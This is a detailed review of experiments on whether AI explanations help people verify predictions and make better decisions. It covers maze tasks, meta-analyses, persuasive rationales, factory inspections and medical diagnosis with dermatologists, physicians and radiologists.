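Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify predictions. Their example is a program that predicts whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the program or solve the maze. If the program draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the good routes quickly and spend their effort on the mazes where the program failed.

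They compare the drawn route to a certificate in computer science, which is information that makes a solution easy to check. For example, one classic problem asks whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

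Checking an explanation may confirm a prediction but not refute it. If a program predicts that a maze can be solved and shows a route that crosses a wall, the maze may still have a valid route. The explanation also has to fit the question. Fok and Weld predict that when a program must pick the nearest of three exits, showing only the route to its chosen exit will not help much, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. They expect the shortest route to each exit to help.

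Most post-hoc explanations describe how a model reached its prediction, and Fok and Weld give two reasons why these descriptions rarely expose mistakes. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, which gives the reviewer no cause to doubt the answer and keeps h low in the break-even condition. It can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the reviewer to reject a right answer and so raises f.

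Highlighting part of a text can be enough for a reader to check a prediction in one task but not in another. If a model predicts that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that confirms it, the reader can accept the answer without reading further. If a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

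On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than the previous section might suggest. People can check a route drawn through a maze even if the program found the exit in some other way. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a model's strengths over time.

To support its thesis, the paper lists 29 combinations of a study and a task. It classifies five as cases where explanations allowed verification: the maze task, two kinds of trivia or factual questions, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. All five showed complementary performance. In 21 others, the explanations did not allow verification and there was no complementary performance. The remaining three are unclear because they showed complementary performance even when people saw only the predictions and confidence scores.

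The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They also describe verifiability as a spectrum, so the classification requires judgment. For example, two of the studies used written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classified the interactive rationales as verifiable and the others as unverifiable, and only the interactive ones led to complementary performance. These labels may be correct, but the results could have influenced them. A stronger test would classify the explanations before the results are known, or vary how easy they are to check within one experiment.

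Mathematics gives another reason to focus on the effort of checking. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how features, predictions and outcomes are related. If R is the best average score that such a reasoner can achieve with the information in brackets, they prove that

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

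The explanation is calculated from the features and the prediction, so it cannot contain information about the right answer that isn't already in them. But people are not ideal reasoners, so an explanation can still help them use information they would otherwise miss.

Guo and colleagues also used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate how informative different explanations are by themselves. Similar cases were more informative than LIME or SHAP scores. But every kind of explanation was much less informative than the full set of features, so a doctor who studied the explanation instead of the X-ray would lose information.

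### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort directly, in five experiments with 731 people. They argue that overreliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by it. Their account is verbal, but a simple version of it says that a person checks a prediction when

chance that it is wrong × gain from correcting it > cost of checking

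Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in trials. For some groups, it also highlighted its route on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes. In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. This fits the account, because following a highlighted route saves much more work in a large maze than in a small one.

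The researchers next gave some people the same route in words, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. These written directions reduced overreliance no more than showing the suggestion alone. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero.

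In the fourth experiment, people also overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If one suggestion in five is wrong and checking always leads to the right exit, checking earns an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent more at the lower one. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, checking would earn only 2.5 cents more per maze at the higher rate. Reviewers of more accurate models therefore have less reason to check, even though they need to be more selective.

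In the last experiment, people could earn 100 credits and see only a suggestion, or earn fewer credits and also see an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

These experiments are better evidence for the verification thesis than the list of past studies, because the researchers registered most of their predictions in advance and changed one thing at a time. But a maze has a definite answer, and the explanations were designed to make every error visible. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP scores do not necessarily show whether a prediction is right, and that their results may not apply to decisions with high stakes or uncertain outcomes. A loan officer, for example, cannot check whether an applicant will repay the way a person can trace a path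 through a maze. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article from Stanford University's HAI institute, Vasconcelos notes that developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand.

Mathematical reasoning should be better at revealing wrong answers, because a reader can check each step. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge whether a language model's answers to competition-style problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. With 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is too small to show that the reasoning made the students less accurate. The result suggests that reasoning adds little for people who can already check the answer.

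People may miss errors partly because of how an explanation is presented. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that people verified a model's reasoning correctly 73.5% of the time when it appeared as ordinary text and up to 85.6% of the time in an interactive display.

More accurate models do not necessarily write reasoning that is easier to check. Zhu and colleagues scored explanations by how well other language models, acting as raters, could use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score gave right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rater that accepted every answer would not score well. The most accurate models tended to have among the lowest scores, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. Training on people's preferences made one model's mistakes harder to spot, perhaps because it made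 all the model's answers more fluent.

Seeing more of a model's output can also help people mostly where the model is already right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to 122 low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's first choice was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

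### What people look at instead

An explanation may also draw attention away from the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts. A program suggested six changes to a month's shift plan, and the staff accepted or declined each one. In one version, every suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

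When the reasons were shown, people spent a median of 63.5% of their viewing time on the shift plan, down from 71.2% without them. The median share they spent on the suggestions and reasons rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. They accepted almost the same number of suggestions, an average of 4.50 out of six with reasons and 4.44 without. Most of those who engaged with the reasons found them useful.

Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this shift in attention as a sign that planners took the reasons as reassurance instead of checking. That is plausible, but the added text also gave planners more to read in that part of the screen. The researchers did not report whether each suggestion was good, so the shift may have been harmless. A planner could reasonably spend less time on the plan if the reason pointed to the right day and the staffing numbers were easy to confirm.

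*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that could measure mistakes as well as attention. Each of 208 online participants saw eight claims, along with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. Everyone could open two source documents for each claim. One group saw only the verdict and certainty, another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

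Overall, they used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the groups did not differ significantly. If choosing more research counts as an override, the results give the following values for the break-even condition.

| Explanation | Wrong verdicts overridden (h) | Right verdicts overridden (f) | h/f | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 27.2% | 2.4 | 83% |
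| Reasons for the verdict | 60.5% | 23.9% | 2.5 | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 67.9% | 28.6% | 2.4 | 55% |

People who saw written reasons opened less of the evidence but judged the verdicts about as well as people who didn't. The reasons may have served as summaries that saved reading, and several participants said they used them to spot errors in the AI's logic. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence is what lets people evaluate an AI's output. Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, but every group had access to it, so the experiment cannot show how much it improved their judgments.

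If further research always led to the right answer, a reviewer with a ratio of 2.4 would improve on a model that is right less than about 71% of the time. The loan forest is right 83% of the time, so a reviewer would need a ratio of at least 4.9 to improve on it.

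## Do explanations improve people's decisions in experiments?

Experiments on explanations use different tasks, models and people, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis pools such results by converting each one to a common scale and averaging them. The usual scale is the standardised mean difference, or effect size:

effect size = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of people's scores

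The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. The meta-analyses below use a version called Hedges' g, which also includes a small correction for studies with few participants.

In the used-car experiment described earlier, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect size of 0.5 would mean about six more correct decisions per hundred, and 0.1 about one more. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 puts the average person with explanations ahead of 69% of people without them. An effect size of 0.1 puts that person ahead of 54%, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

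### The average effect

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people made decisions that were either right or wrong.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
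| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The first row mostly reflects the value of the prediction. The second row isolates the effect of the explanation. On the used-car task, an effect of 0.09 would mean about one extra correct decision per hundred.

Even that average may be too high, because the weaker studies found larger benefits. Without the four weakest, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. A study is at risk of bias if, for example, its researchers do not say how they assigned people to groups, drop participants afterwards or report only some results. Haag also used a fairly lenient standard, counting a study as low-risk even if its researchers had not published an analysis plan in advance.

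By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.09. Most experiments in this section had a few hundred people in total, so a nonsignificant result from one of them rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

Haag also compared kinds of explanation, again against the prediction alone.

| Kind | Effect size | 95% interval |
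|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the interval for feature attribution excludes zero. The other two intervals are wide enough to include the same effect, and the differences between the three could easily be due to chance, so feature attribution is not necessarily the best kind of explanation. The comparison does not include rationales written by language models.

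Explanations seem to make little difference to accuracy in most experiments, with a few exceptions. Chance could not explain about half of the variation between results, but when Haag removed five unusual results, that share fell to 15% and the average effect hardly changed, at 0.10. Haag still argues that the average could hide large benefits in some settings and harm in others, and concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task and on how the explanation presents its information.

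### Compared with the better of the two alone

A second meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), applied the stricter test of complementary performance to 74 studies. On average, people working with a model did worse than the better of the two alone. When the people were more accurate than the model, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but when the model was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the model. Neither explanations nor showing the model's confidence produced complementary performance.

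Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They suspected that participants had done badly because the studies gave them no chance to learn. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or being told the right answer after each decision (outcome feedback). Only ten of the studies gave any of their participants this feedback.

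| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Effect size against the better alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The −0.31 is consistent with Haag's +0.09 because the two figures measure different things. Suppose loan officers decide 78 applications in 100 correctly when they see the forest's prediction, and 79 when they also see an explanation. The explanation helps slightly, but the forest alone gets 83 right, four more than the officers with explanations.

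Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the model is. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The interval for studies with feedback includes zero and is based on 24 results from at most ten studies. None of those studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors in the original meta-analysis, and the pattern held.

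However, in an experiment outside that set, Marusich and colleagues told all 320 participants after every choice whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. Each person made only 20 decisions in the main test, which may be too few to learn much about a model.

### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Individual experiments suggest that people respond to explanations, usually by accepting more of the model's advice, so an average effect near zero doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore them.

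Bansal and colleagues ran experiments on tasks where people and the model were about equally accurate. People working with the model did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

The used-car experiment, published in 2026, separates the two effects more clearly. Besides the groups described earlier, Mishra and colleagues had two groups that also saw two separate verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and the other only on specifications such as mileage. Each row of the table averages over the other part of the design.

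| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations significantly increased acceptance of right advice. The small drop in overrides of wrong advice could have been due to chance, but there was no sign of the increase that better error detection would produce. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, the changes add up to a gain in accuracy:

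0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9 percentage points

Explanations improved decisions in this experiment, but any change that made participants more willing to accept the advice, such as a more confident tone, would have helped in much the same way. Even the most accurate group, which saw both explanations and separate verdicts, was right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if its members had accepted all the advice.

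When the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, showing them to participants made people more likely to accept the overall advice, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and overrides of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants apparently treated agreement as confirmation, but the overall advice was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same language model and could share its mistakes.

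### Persuasive and neutral rationales

If explanations work partly by persuasion, the wording of a rationale should matter. Marusich and colleagues tested this with two tasks, predicting whether a person earned more than a certain income and whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions. One group of participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a rationale that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

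Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the rationales became more persuasive. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral rationale than with none. The extremely persuasive rationales did not increase reliance further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. People also took longest to decide when they saw these rationales.

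In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that rationales increased people's acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as their acceptance of correct ones. This would explain why people relied on the predictions more without becoming more accurate. It also suggests that a plain, neutral tone is not enough to prevent overreliance.

Other studies with language models had similar results for accuracy. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model commented on how each feature of a case might have contributed to a prediction. These comments did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether shown one at a time or all together. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues is a partial exception on reliance, because written reasons did not change how often people used the AI's verdict.

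In a study of 257 medical students, *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found that explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. With effects of that size, explanations raise overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. Most AI systems in use would meet that condition, but the explanations made students worse at catching the AI's errors.

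Explanations can also make people less willing to accept advice. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted task-relevant details. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gender highlighted, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others, so a poor reason was not a reliable sign of a wrong answer, as with the model that detected snow.

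### Screening innovation proposals

Most of these experiments used online volunteers and artificial tasks. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment that came closer to ordinary work. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals and made 3,002 decisions. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI's recommendations, and a third also saw a written rationale for each one.

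Lane and colleagues found that rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, but that these evaluators made no better decisions than those who saw only recommendations. Evaluators followed more persuasive and consistent rationales more closely. They also found signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that were unconventional but had high potential.

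Accounts of the experiment differ on whether evaluators with rationales did better than those working alone. The 2025 conference paper reports that both groups with AI help did better. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In both versions, adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance but not decision quality.

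The experiment measured "quality" as agreement with experts, because nobody yet knows which proposals will succeed. According to Wright, the researchers counted a rejection as a mistake if an independent panel of experts thought the proposal should have advanced.

An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), found that the effect depended on the criterion. On subjective criteria, both experts and non-experts followed the AI about 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Subjective criteria are harder to check against the proposal, so evaluators may have had little basis for rejecting a fluent argument.

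### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence that explanations help comes from two experiments with professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps with factory workers and radiologists who were looking for faults in images.

The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In the final sample, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as missing components. With each image, they saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, and they knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half of the workers also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. All of them had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image.

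In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. They saw a similar score, with or without a heat map.

Senoner and colleagues mainly measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of case:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faultless cases passed + share of faulty cases caught)

Passing every circuit board would give an ordinary accuracy of 86%, because most boards are fine, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

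| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faulty cases caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps improved balanced accuracy in both experiments without slowing people down. The factory workers became better at accepting correct predictions and at overriding wrong ones. The radiologists improved only at accepting correct ones: they raised fewer false alarms with heat maps but caught the same share of lesions.

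The software's published scores imply that it missed two of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged three of the 172 good ones, so it was right about 195 of the 200. Under the break-even condition, a worker could improve on it only by overriding its wrong predictions at more than 39 times the rate at which they overrode its right ones.

| Experiment | Ratio needed | Ratio without explanation | Ratio with explanation |
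|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 39 | 13 | 69 |
| Radiologists | 9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Used cars | 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The workers who saw heat maps passed the threshold. Based on the rates, they judged about 197 of every 200 boards correctly, compared with 187 for workers who saw only the score. This is a clear case of complementary performance, though they outperformed the software alone by about two boards in 200.

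The radiologists did not reach their threshold. By the same calculation, the software was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays, and radiologists with heat maps were right about 39. But this comparison counts all errors equally. The software missed two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average. A hospital that considers a missed lesion much worse than an unnecessary scan could reasonably prefer the radiologists' decisions.

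### Why the factory experiment succeeded

Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory workers' task to online workers with no expertise in the subject. Heat maps raised the online workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The researchers argue that explanations let experts compare a prediction with what they know about the subject, but this is probably not the main reason for the factory result, since people without that knowledge improved almost as much.

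A more likely reason is that the heat maps made predictions quick to check. The software highlighted where a board differed from a faultless one, and the workers had a picture of a faultless board beside them. They could compare the highlighted spot in the two pictures and see whether a component was missing. Without a heat map, they had to search the whole board in about ten seconds. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make predictions easier to verify.

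A chest X-ray doesn't allow such a comparison. A heat map can direct a radiologist to a shadow, but the radiologist still has to judge whether it is a lesion. That may be why heat maps did not help radiologists override wrong predictions. But only five of the 50 predictions were wrong, so the apparent drop from 57.7% to 50.8% could depend on one or two unusual images.

Part of the benefit may also have come from reassurance. Senoner and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the software was, and people who saw only a score rejected many correct predictions. A factory might have gotten some of the same benefit by telling workers that about 97% of the software's predictions were correct. No group in the experiment received this information, so the experiment cannot show how much the heat maps would have added.

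### What laboratory tasks can show about expert work

Researchers can randomly split people into two groups, give both the same cases and predictions, and show an explanation to only one group. Any difference between the groups' decisions beyond chance is then due to the explanation. Ordinary work rarely allows this comparison because the cases, people and software all change at once.

The comparison is informative only if researchers measure the decisions themselves. Many studies instead ask people whether they find explanations helpful, or have them guess what the model will predict. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared these methods with actual decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), and found that neither reliably predicted how well people decided. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment, people who saw reasons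 for the AI's verdict rated its explanations more useful than people who saw only a restatement of the verdict, but they were no better at judging when to use the AI's verdict.

The size of an effect is harder to generalize to a workplace, partly because researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong about half of the claims in the fact-checking experiment, a quarter of the used cars and one in 40 circuit boards. People who see many errors may stay more alert than a loan officer whose software rarely fails. Faults were also more common than usual in both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, appearing in 14% of images.

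Researchers also choose the task that participants are given. In a trial run, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge whether each claim was true. Participants read the source documents closely and often ignored the AI. The researchers then asked people instead to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and added a five-minute limit. This made the experiment more informative about reliance on AI, but fact-checkers at work might behave more like the people in the trial run.

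Expertise changes the effect of explanations less than critics of laboratory studies might expect. Rationales swayed both expert and non-expert evaluators of innovation proposals, and heat maps helped online workers almost as much as factory staff. Expertise can still improve the decisions themselves. In a study by Mishra and colleagues that excluded professional car dealers, ordinary buyers who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice.

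These experiments may differ most from expert work in how long people use the model. A loan officer may see predictions from the same forest for years and could come to recognise the applications it handles badly. Explanations might help the officer learn to do this even if they do not improve any single decision, but a session of 20 or 30 decisions is too short to test that. Experience alone may not teach the officer much. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn well from quick, accurate feedback and poorly from slow or noisy feedback. A factory can test a rejected circuit board the same day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

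## How do doctors and patients use explanations of a diagnosis?

A doctor can compare an explanation with years of training, but a patient who photographs a mole and asks an AI about it has much less to compare it with. Xu and colleagues tested both groups in the dermatology study (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) that supplied the earlier examples of similar images and written rationales. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), gives the published version's two main results for lay people as about 13% and 21%, which match the preprint's 13.4 and 21.1 percentage points. The more detailed figures below come from the preprint.

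### Lay people judging moles

The first part of the study had 623 participants without medical training. Each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and a confidence score. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V.

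Participants were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

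Written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, neither the extra gain nor the extra loss is statistically significant by itself, but written explanations did make people's accuracy depend significantly more on whether the AI was right. The change in accuracy was 34.5 points better when the AI was right than when it was wrong, compared with 23.2 points for the prediction alone.

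Written explanations still came out ahead on average because the AI was right five times in six. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, the text would help overall whenever the AI's accuracy a satisfied

4.8 × a > 6.5 × (1 − a), which means a > 0.575

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they are not for moles. Across all the displays, the AI's help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The AI therefore spared people some false alarms without clearly helping them find cancer. Participants would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction.

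Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who read text improved about 11 points more than people who saw a heat map, and about 9 points more than people who saw similar images. This suggests readers responded to fluent text whether or not it described the mole well. According to Columbia DBMI, doctors may therefore have to talk a patient out of a wrong diagnosis before they can discuss the right one. However, the participants were judging photographs of strangers' moles, and people might read more carefully if the mole were their own.

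### Physicians on a harder task

The second part of the study involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. Each also saw 12 photographs, but had to name the disease themselves and could enter up to three diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. Without the AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time.

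| Display | Gain in first answer | Gain in any of three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
| With heat map | 21.6 points | 48.8 points |
| With similar images | 21.0 points | 43.8 points |
| With written explanation | 17.7 points | 36.9 points |

The physicians' first answers improved most with the prediction alone and least with a written explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors because they check its suggestions against what they know.

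The data do not establish that the physicians resisted the AI's wrong diagnoses, because their unaided accuracy was already low and could not fall much further. A physician who would have been wrong without the AI and adopts its wrong diagnosis shows no change in accuracy. Lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so a wrong prediction could lower their accuracy much more. To measure resistance, researchers would need to count how often the physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

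The evidence of underreliance is clearer. With the AI's help, physicians' first answers were right about 33% of the time on the four main conditions, while the AI was right about 80% of the time. Physicians therefore put the AI's diagnosis first in at most 41% (33/80) of the cases where it was right. Many evidently listed it second or third, since counting all three answers raises their accuracy to about 60%.

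That 80% also overstated the AI's accuracy, because the researchers chose photographs on which it did better. Its balanced accuracy on the four conditions was 47.8%, so a physician would have been right to have some doubts about it.

Written explanations had one benefit for physicians, which was that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without the AI. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist.

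### Medical students and the order of events

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them directly cannot show the effect of training. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

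This supports the idea that expertise protects people, but the measure of deference partly reflects skill. If the AI makes two mistakes, a physician who ignores it completely and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 78% chance (0.885²) of also getting both cases wrong, and so will probably count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants did worse before seeing the AI. The problem is less serious for lay people, because someone who is right 70% of the time would miss both cases only 9% of the time.

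The researchers also varied when people saw the AI's answer. Half the participants judged each photograph without the answer and then saw it. The others saw it from the start, then reconsidered after the software hid it. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI's answer first led to worse results for both lay people and physicians when that answer was wrong. But final accuracy across all cases differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians.

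When participants saw the AI first, the share who were deferential rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19.0 points among physicians who read written explanations. Neither increase was significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Xu told Columbia DBMI that the effect was particularly strong for those physicians. Seeing the AI first could plausibly make people more deferential, but the study is weak evidence for this.

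### Three ways to write an explanation

GPT-4V's rationales were short lists of reasons for a label that another model had chosen. A language model that makes the diagnosis itself can present it in other ways. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three of them with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a brief description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

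- a short answer with one diagnosis and little or no reasoning
- a list of five possible diagnoses, with a brief comment on each
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers kept GPT-4's mistakes in the output. The last column below covers cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

| Output | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnosis accepted |
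|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning did significantly better than every other group and beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points. This is one of the better results for explanations in medicine. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, though, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate.

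Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The reasoning still had an advantage when they accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. It had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They point out that this second analysis leaves out the cases where the format could make the most difference.

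They also conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but it helped only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or the short answer. Mistakes in the reasoning did not make them less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. They accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% when it was right.

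The list did badly even though doctors are used to considering several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists. This is surprising because radiologists who saw the reasoning overrode about 70% of wrong diagnoses and at most 9% of right ones, a ratio of more than 7. The break-even ratio for a model that is right 80% of the time is only 4. But the questions were open-ended, so a radiologist could replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

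### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

An earlier experiment suggests why written explanations can be risky even for people with medical training. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, participants judged whether a finding that an AI suggested, such as pneumonia, was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with text and 20 with both.

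Across all cases, participants were about equally accurate with each of the four displays. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. On average, participants ranked the AI that wrote text first and the one that drew heat maps last, and they thought the heat-map AI was 17% less accurate, even though the same classifier made all the predictions.

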